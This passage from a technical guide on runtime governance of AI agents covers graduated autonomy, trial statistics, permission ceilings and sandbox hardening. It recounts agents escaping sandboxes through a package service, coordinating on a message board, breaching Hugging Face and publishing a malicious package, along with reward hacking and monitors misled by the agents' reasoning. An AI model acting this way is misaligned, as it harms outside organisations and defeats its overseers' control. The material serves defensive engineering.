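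*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends requiring explicit authorisation for any action that can't be compensated for later. The shop's tool list already leaves out emailing customers and querying their real data. If the developers later add an email tool, they could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it and limit the agent to 20 messages a day. The delay gives someone a chance to cancel a message, and the limit keeps a mistake from reaching every customer.

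Merged code can also have effects that remain after it is reverted. Suppose a faulty fix overcharges 300 customers over a weekend. On Monday a developer can restore the old code in a few minutes, but the shop still has to find and refund 300 orders. If the shop had released the fix to 5% of customers first, it would have had about 15 orders to refund.

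## Extending autonomy after demonstrated reliability

A developer at the shop still reads and merges every fix the agent proposes. If the fixes are good, this soon becomes the slowest part of the work, and the developers will want to merge some fixes without review. Graduated autonomy means expanding an agent's permissions in steps as evidence of its reliability grows, and reducing them when that evidence weakens.

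### One full cycle for routine merges

The developers should keep a separate record for each kind of action, because a hundred good code fixes are little evidence of how well the agent would change order records. Taneja and Weber explain that OATS, the system that classifies commands by their consequences, counts clean runs separately for each resource and each class of action. An agent can therefore earn permission to edit one repository's documentation without getting any closer to permission to read a credentials file.

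The shop could begin with routine merges. It might define these as fixes that change at most 50 lines, affect only source code and tests, leave the login and payment code alone, and pass on the test server. They can go through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What a developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose only | Opens a draft pull request | Reviews the fix, edits it if necessary and merges it |
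| Act with approval | Asks to merge the fix | Approves or refuses that exact change |
| Act and report | Merges the fix and reports it | Reads every fix within a working day and reverts bad ones |
| Act alone | Merges the fix | Checks a random one in ten |

In the last two stages, the shop releases each fix to 5% of customers first, so a bad one affects few orders before someone reverts it. The agent still can't push to the main branch. It can only submit a pull request for merging, and the repository checks that the pull request fits the definition.

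Suppose the agent starts in January by proposing fixes, and by August its record is long enough that it is allowed to merge routine fixes and report them afterwards. In September it merges a fix that rounds some discounts the wrong way, so a few customers pay too much. A developer reverts the fix the next morning and requires approval for routine merges again.

The agent can still run tests and install approved packages, because the mistake is unrelated to those tasks. If a planted instruction in a bug report had caused the problem, the developers would need to restrict everything the agent does after reading bug reports. In this case they find that no test covers rounding, add one, and start a new count.

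The promotion took seven months and the demotion took a few minutes. It makes sense for demotion to be faster, because an unnecessary demotion only adds some review time, while a late one can lead to the loss of real orders.

### How published schemes set the level

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a similar ladder for agents on Amazon's cloud service. Software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 for its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

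| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | None | Reading and listing |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Writing as well, with a person's approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Executing and modifying, with a review of anomalies |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum or the software detects an injection. The five-point gap between the scores for entering and leaving a tier stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth.

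Without the separate minimum for safety, an agent with perfect marks elsewhere and zero for safety would score 80, enough for T3. Operators' rejections also limit the safety score, so if they reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. When one agent delegates an action to another, the action gets the lower of their two tiers.

This pattern's weakness is that one score covers everything an agent does. The shop's agent could move up a tier by reading files well and then be allowed to change things it had never changed before. AWS also gives no results from using the pattern.

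ExxonMobil, the oil company, sets levels by judgement instead of a score. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, explain that its reviewers first assess what a system can do, on a scale from C1 to C5. This limits how much autonomy the system could have. The reviewers then choose an Allowed Autonomy Level by considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable for them:

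- **A1:** the agent does a single task when a person calls it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- **A3:** it carries out multi-step work under supervision. Its actions need approval, unless people can reverse them or limit the harm in some other way.
- **A4:** people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps.
- **A5:** people set only the policies.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one autonomy level below what they are capable of. One finds gaps in drilling data and starts jobs to fill them. It could work at A4 but runs at A3 because a badly chosen job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

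The framework gives good reasons for restricting a capable agent, but doesn't specify how many successes would justify a higher level of autonomy. Under it, a company can move a system from A2 to A3 as its rollback tools mature and its confidence grows, and move it back if conditions change.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. For example, an agent with only a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, while a much more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. The essay defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It also proposes that an outside body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves, so that other developers know what to expect. Zheng and colleagues object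 that the five levels come with no method for assessing capabilities or the consequences of a mistake.

A record from one job may also be a poor guide to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public, verifiable history, from trust, which is the standard that a particular person or company sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still not be trusted with a dangerous task. Under the proposal, agents with little trust would have spending caps and compulsory oversight, and those with a good reputation would have fewer checks.

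An agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for specific skills, and judging how the agent did its work. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of a task, often with a person's approval, regardless of the agent's reputation. If the reputation suddenly dropped, software would cancel the agent's access tokens and those of any agents it had delegated to. They haven't tested the proposal, but separating skills would fix the main problem with AWS's single score.

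### How many clean trials an agent needs

A clean record can't prove that an agent never fails, but it can rule out high failure rates. Suppose each trial is independent and the agent fails with probability *ε*. The chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. To rule out a failure rate of *ε* with 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than *δ* = 0.05. Setting (1 − *ε*)^*N* = *δ* and taking logarithms gives

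*N* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − *ε*)

After ten trials without a failure, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. Ten trials are therefore too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The bound is not the chance that the eleventh action will fail, which Taneja and Weber calculate to be about 8.3% for someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. They acknowledge that OATS still promotes a class of action after ten clean approvals by default. Fifty actions without a failure, the length of AWS's window, would lower the bound to 5.8%.

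Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes ten routine merges a week and writes one script a week to correct order data. The table gives the trials needed at 95% confidence and how long each kind of work would take to supply them:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Routine merges | Database changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 2% | 149 | 15 weeks | 3 years |
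| 1% | 299 | 30 weeks | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 years | 58 years |

The shop can decide what failure rate to accept by comparing the cost of review with the cost of an error. If reviewing a routine merge takes $20 of a developer's time and a bad merge costs $2,000 on average, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than 1% of merges are bad. The agent therefore needs 299 clean merges, or about seven months. This assumes that reviewers would catch every bad merge. If they catch only half, the threshold rises to 2%.

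A wrong change to the order database might cost $50,000, and checking the script might cost $50. Skipping the check therefore saves money only if fewer than 0.1% of the agent's scripts are wrong. Demonstrating that error rate would take 58 years, so a developer should keep running those scripts, because the agent's record alone will never justify letting it change the database unsupervised.

In OATS, a single rejection resets the count to zero. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would need an average of 965 approvals to get 149 in a row. By the same formula, reaching 299 in a row would take about 1,920 approvals for an agent that fails 1% of the time and about 350 for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

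However, both agents would eventually qualify, which undermines the 95% confidence. The formula assumes one planned series of trials, but a rule that allows unlimited restarts will sooner or later promote an unreliable agent by luck. The developers should therefore consider the whole record, including failures before the latest run. They could also decide in advance to allow one failure in a longer trial, which would need 473 merges to rule out a 1% failure rate.

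### Why these numbers are minimums

The formula treats every trial as independent, but an agent's successes often come in groups. If the 299 merges came in 30 batches of closely related fixes, and each batch tended to succeed or fail as a whole, the shop would effectively have closer to 30 independent trials. A failure rate of about 9.5% would still be possible.

The work may also change. Suppose 250 of the merges corrected wording on product pages and only 49 changed how the shop calculates prices, which is riskier. Those 49 merges alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to 5.9% for price calculations. The developers can count the two kinds separately to avoid this problem, though each record then takes longer to build. If the shop kept 100 separate records at 95% confidence, up to about five unreliable ones could also qualify by luck.

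Supervision makes the approval record harder to interpret. Taneja and Weber point out that OATS measures the failure rate while a person reviews each action, but the operator needs the rate after review stops. They know of no way to estimate that rate from the approval record alone.

Careless approvals widen the gap. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 clean approvals in a row from a reviewer who catches every failure. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewer caught failures at that rate, the same agent would have a 67% chance of a clean record. The shop should therefore count a merge as clean only if nobody has to revert or correct it within, say, 30 days.

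The agent may also behave differently when nobody is watching. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognized that researchers were testing them or adjusted their behavior to do well in training or evaluation. After giving the agent more autonomy, the shop should keep checking a random sample of merges without telling the agent which ones. AWS mixes a small share of made-up tasks, for which the correct behavior is known, into an agent's ordinary work, then checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order.

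### When the agent is no longer the one that earned the record

A good record applies to the system that produced it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines that system as the model plus its harness, including its instructions, memory and tools. A new model may choose different actions, a changed tool may have wider effects, and a new subagent may use permissions that nobody assessed it for. Even if the system stays the same, its permissions may not be appropriate for a new phase of the task, such as deploying code after testing it.

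They propose that each permission come with a list of changes that don't invalidate it. If anything else changes, the system suspends the permission before the agent's next action, even if that action would have been within the old limits. The shop's list could include new bug reports and ordinary code updates, but not a new model, a new tool or a change to the agent's standing instructions.

Changes outside the agent can also reduce its authority. The main example in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) is a trading agent whose owner tested it in calm markets. If the market becomes volatile, the tests no longer apply, and the agent is limited to smaller trades, trades with approval, or recommendations only. It can regain that authority when suitable evidence is available again.

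Each change in authority gets a new version number. If the agent queues a large trade under version 41 and version 42 lowers the agent's limit, the software rejects the trade just before execution. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show that it prevents harm in real markets.

Starting from zero after every change would be impractical. If the shop replaces its model every three months, each model will make only about 130 routine merges, so none would reach 299. Even a perfect record over those 130 merges would leave a failure rate of 2.3% possible. The developers could keep one model version for longer, but they would miss improvements and eventually lose access to the old version.

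Teams can get some evidence of a new version's reliability sooner by testing it before it does real work. In AWS's pattern, any change to an agent's prompt, settings or tool definitions sends the new version to a staging environment for testing. The tests have known answers, and some imitate attacks. A single unauthorised tool call in an attack test blocks the release.

### Testing for reliability

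A single run of each test is weak evidence of reliability, since the agent might fail the same task the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting similar results from repeated runs. Robustness means still succeeding when tools fail or someone rewords the request. Predictability means that the agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety concerns how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

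To measure consistency, they run each task several times and calculate the share of successes, *p*. The task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. The measure is deliberately separate from ability, so an agent needs both a high success rate and high consistency.

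Researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. Over 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Consistency remained low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording.

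Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the general-assistant tasks, some had become worse at telling which of their answers were wrong. A rule that lets the shop's agent merge whenever it is confident depends on that ability. Recent models also broke fewer rules in customer service. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is similar to what can go wrong with discount codes.

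The tests used two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so the results may not apply to a coding agent. They also left out deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum standards for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live use, and that the standards rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but would be a bad choice to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

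The shop could test a new model on 60 bugs the shop has already fixed, running each one five times, rewording some of the reports and making some package downloads fail. The 300 runs would cover only 60 bugs, so they wouldn't all be independent trials, and the model may have seen some of the fixes if its working copy includes the repository's history. But the runs would take a few days instead of seven months, and they could justify restarting the new model at "act with approval" instead of "propose only".

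### Evidence about harm that takes several steps

An agent can cause some harms only by succeeding at several steps in a row. To publish the customer list, for example, the shop's agent might have to find a weakness in its sandbox, obtain a credential, reach the database and get the data past the proxy. Testers rarely see an agent complete the whole sequence, so they often test each step separately, starting the agent at that step and recording whether it succeeds.

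Even if an agent fails every test, the whole chain may not be practically impossible for it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on what the agent keeps after a failure. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four steps and makes 100 attempts in total, each at a single step. If each failure sends it back to the start, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all four. If it keeps the steps it has already passed, the chance is about 1.8%.

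The same clean record can therefore justify very different limits on the number of attempts, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. With ten failed tests at each of the four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can guarantee, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the chain is at most 1%. That guarantee covers up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

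This is another reason for the shop to delete its agent's virtual machine after each bug, since the agent then loses whatever it has gained there. Notes left in the repository could still carry progress to the next task. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was in the tests, whatever it has learned since. The tests can't confirm this assumption, and a persistent agent that learns from its failures could easily make it false.

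### Whether a good record should raise the limit

A permission ceiling is a limit on an agent's authority that no record of good performance can raise. Zhang and Zhang argue that any system which rewards performance with permissions needs one. If *B* is the set of effects the user has allowed and *R* is the set the agent's record would justify, the agent's current permissions are

*P* = *R* ∩ *B*

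A better record can enlarge *R*, but *P* never extends beyond *B*. Only a new decision by the user can change *B*.

Their main argument is that the agent often produces the evidence used to decide whether it gets more autonomy. The shop's agent writes both fixes and tests, so a fix could pass the agent's own tests and still introduce a flaw. An attacker who controls what the agent reads could also make it behave well until it gets more access. With a ceiling, neither the agent nor the attacker can gain more than the user has already accepted. This guarantee holds only if software outside the agent's control checks every action and correctly judges its possible effects.

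OATS is stricter. It never promotes 13 of its 33 classes of action, including reading credentials, running destructive commands, deploying, and merging into protected branches, and operators can't change this in the settings. Taneja and Weber reason that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Under this rule, a developer would always have to approve the shop's routine merges, because they go into the protected main branch.

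The best reason to change a limit is that the potential damage can change. When the hosting company Railway began delaying deletions by 48 hours, deleting a volume through its API became much less dangerous, even though the agents doing it were no more reliable. Similarly, the shop can release a fix to 5% of customers and revert it within minutes, so a small merge is no longer an unrecoverable action. OATS's rule depends on the class of the action and doesn't account for such safeguards.

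Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the benefits lost by not using them grow until they outweigh the risk, provided that developers can limit the damage. For this reason, the company now gives Claude internal access that it once refused. It kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market in April 2026 because the potential damage was too great, but it expects to release models of similar ability more widely as other organisations secure their systems.

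Anthropic's account is good evidence that a fixed limit can become outdated, and the company says its developers are more productive with the extra access. The account is weaker evidence that the change was safe, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the extra access has led to an incident.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because people decided to change Anthropic's limits, which Zhang and Zhang also allow. They rule out a system that raises its own limit automatically when a score is high enough. AWS's pattern comes close to such a system, since a score of 96 leads to full access unless the company has set other limits.

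The shop can set a ceiling on the agent's autonomy in January and review it every six months. The developers could raise it if a new safeguard, such as a tested rollback, has reduced the damage an error can do. They should also require a good record, but that alone should not be enough, and the agent should have no part in the decision. For now the ceiling would allow up to "act alone" for routine merges and "propose only" for database changes, and it would rule out direct pushes to the main branch and access to real customer data.

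### How people and companies extend trust in practice

Most people who use agents don't count trials. According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching for problems, which resembles the shop's "act and report" stage.

This could be a sensible response to experience or a sign of approval fatigue. The people who keep using Claude Code may differ from those who stop, so the figures don't show that individual users change their habits. Anthropic also warns that supervising this way requires enough skill and attention to notice when the agent goes off track. Such supervision gets harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several at once.

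OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company extended, reduced and then restored a whole model's autonomy. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model, which was designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, so their good behavior partly reflected a lack of persistence.

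OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't caught this kind of behavior. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity.

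Staff then regained limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work against known failures, but weaker evidence that they work against new ones, which were the original problem.

OpenAI has since set out different safeguards for research, staff use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During research, sandboxes contain the model. When staff begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. At release, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

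OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should also have to document a model's safety before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody has had a chance to study.

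## Testing the limits and responding when they fail

Whenever the shop gives its agent more freedom, it assumes that the limits around the agent work. Ordinary work may never reveal that a limit has failed, so the developers have to try the forbidden actions themselves and confirm that each one is refused.

### Trying what the rules forbid

The attempts should come from inside the agent's virtual machine and use the agent's account:

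| Attempt | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read a dummy password file outside the clone | Refused | The sandbox's file settings |
| Edit a deployment setting with the file tool, then with a script | Refused both times | The harness's rule and the sandbox |
| Open an unlisted website through the proxy, then directly | Refused both times | The allowlist and the firewall |
| Push an empty change to "main" with the push tool, then with a script | Refused both times | The harness's rule and the Git proxy |
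| Save a file in the package store | Refused | The store's own permissions |
| Call a tool named "deploy" | Refused | The harness's tool list |
| Download an approved package and push to "agent/test" | Succeeds | Whether the other results mean anything |

Some attempts use two routes because different software guards each route. The last row is needed because a virtual machine with a broken network connection would otherwise pass every network test.

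A fixed script, not the model, should make these attempts. If the developers ask a model to push to the main branch, it may decline, and they still won't know whether the proxy works. The harness can submit the tool calls as if the model had requested them. The password is a dummy and the change is empty so that the test does no harm if a limit fails.

The shop can run the script whenever it creates a virtual machine, and set the harness not to start the agent if any result is wrong. It should also run the script after any change to the model, the harness, the allowlist or a service the agent uses. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap in the limits. For example, one developer might let the package store accept uploads for another project, and a second might give the agent the token for that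 project.

The script covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Past misbehaviour is a good source of further tests. OpenAI, for example, replayed cases involving the model that had posted its results on GitHub. In one of the low-severity cases that the new safeguards missed, the model explored its user's other live machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter other employees' machines. The shop should be stricter and count any attempt to enter another machine as a failed test, since its agent has no reason to make one.

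### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

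The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal OpenAI service that fetched packages from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to send other requests through it. They also left notes there that agents working on separate tasks found and answered.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent that can't download the files for its task tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails |
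| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in the service asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
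| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service crash; OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories |
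| 19 July | An alert about unusual credential activity leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

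Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the hidden answer. They had read public material about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they searched for a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and the extra work didn't improve their scores.

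The agents also influenced one another. One paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face was outside its task. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and one persuaded its peers not to email the owner of a dataset. These refusals are encouraging, but they couldn't protect Hugging Face because other agents continued the attack.

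### The warnings and the missing monitors

OpenAI had three chances to stop this before any agent entered Hugging Face. A team noticed the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the company stopped the evaluation. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. After the crash in early July, staff blocked the flaw they knew about, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the service. But the people leading that response didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They repaired the software without dealing with the agents' habit of looking for ways out, and agents were back on the internet within about a day after the evaluations resumed.

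OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, models that read another model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but nobody had connected them to these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

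The evaluations also lacked the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that OpenAI uses in its products. The company later built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. Adding the production harness and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold compared with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report, which refers to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another.

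This is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and the software around it. But a hundredfold reduction doesn't contain the agents, especially when they can share what they find. Only one agent had to discover the 14 credentials for every agent reading the message board to have them.

### When the boundary was never there

Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, but they didn't have to escape the test environments first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in tests built by the same outside partner. In each prompt, the model was given a fictional target and told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were misconfigured and connected to the open internet.

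In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

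Finding flaws in a boundary takes a different test from checking whether the boundary exists. A tester would have needed as much skill and persistence as the agents to find the flaws in OpenAI's package service. In Anthropic's case, one attempt to open an outside website from inside the environment would probably have been enough to show that the boundary was missing. The shop's script makes that attempt every time a virtual machine starts.

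In a third case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one of the models was Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI says its models also went beyond the scope of the test in some cases.

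| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the boundary | Present, but the agents broke it | Missing, though the testers thought it was there | Deliberately open |
| What might have prevented the harm | Skilled attacks on every service the agents could reach | A simple connection test | Narrower access and live monitoring |

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. Before resuming, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments.

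Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but it no longer treats the incidents as mainly operational failures. The company says its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered three of the cases, was too quick to treat the models' statements that they were in a simulation as evidence of what they believed.

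For the later assessment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

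In a simulated version of this case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. This makes the 30% hard to interpret, but the rate is still far too high to justify relying on a model to notice that its boundary is missing.

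Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI's monitors did well on its incident because its agents described their misconduct openly. Monitors that read reasoning are therefore a useful addition, but a separate check should cover what the agent did. Auto mode, whose reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents.

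### Closing the ways around a sandbox

An agent can use any service it can reach as a way out, so developers should treat each one as part of the sandbox's boundary. For the shop, these services include the package store, the two proxies, the service that looks up network addresses and the computer that stores the logs. The agent should be able to download from the package store but not save anything there. The store shouldn't fetch anything from the internet at the agent's request, but a separate job can load approved packages into it.

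Each virtual machine should also have its own credentials. OpenAI had given many agents one shared credential for the package service, and the agents left each other notes there without exploiting any software flaw. Separate credentials wouldn't prevent this if the service let every agent write, but the records would show which agent had written each note.

Independent layers of protection make an escape much less likely, provided that no route avoids them all. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past the sandbox and, separately, a 1% chance of getting past the firewall. The chance of getting past both is

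0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a shared service offers a way around both. The total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%

This is about 50 times as high, and strengthening the sandbox or the firewall would hardly reduce it. The probabilities are invented, and a single random trial doesn't reflect how long a persistent agent can keep searching. But OpenAI's package service had much the same effect. The company has since removed that service from the research environment. It requires risky code to run in virtual machines, and it restricts network access both at the sandbox and separately in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

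Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time. The grader rewarded this, which taught the model that breaking limits can earn a reward. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

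The shop can give its agent a tool for reporting that it can't fix a bug, with a field for the reason. The developers shouldn't count these reports against the agent when they decide whether to promote it, or the agent will again have an incentive to finish by any means. The two-hour limit on each bug also helps, since persistence made OpenAI's agents more dangerous.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested related measures at Anthropic. Siren gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehaved there much less often than earlier models. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three remedies, separately and together: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reviewing its actions with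 auto mode, and giving it tools to report and view weaknesses in the sandbox.

The simple remedies reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction that large would lower a rate of 30% to about 1.2%. Siren's situations are designed to be tempting, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. But the remedies take little effort, and the shop can add a description of the sandbox to its agent's standing instructions the same day.

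### Recording refused attempts

Developers should log what an agent tried to do as well as what it did, because a refused attempt can be the first sign that the agent is looking for a way out. In OpenAI's incident, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed on 6 July. The first successful connection came about 35 hours later, so an alert on the failures could have given staff more than a day to investigate.

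For each action, the shop's log should contain the time, the task, the versions of the model and harness, the exact request, the rule applied and the result. It should also record which network connections were open to that virtual machine, so that a later search doesn't miss runs with internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, but it had overlooked another set with access, which included the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, 9.2 million of which needed a closer review by Claude, and found no other incident of similar severity.

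Most blocked actions are harmless, so alerts should depend on the pattern. One blocked download usually means a missing package. Five attempts to reach the same package by different routes suggest the agent is trying to get around the limit. Operators can also plant a decoy credential that works nowhere and has no legitimate use. Any attempt to use it is a reason to stop the agent, whether the attempt came from the agent or an attacker's code.

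### Deciding who can stop the agent

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, but let the run continue. The company now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

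The shop needs similar rules, written before anything goes wrong:

| Sign | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One blocked request | The harness logs it | The developer who reviews the fix |
| Repeated attempts to get around a refusal | The harness pauses the task | Any developer |
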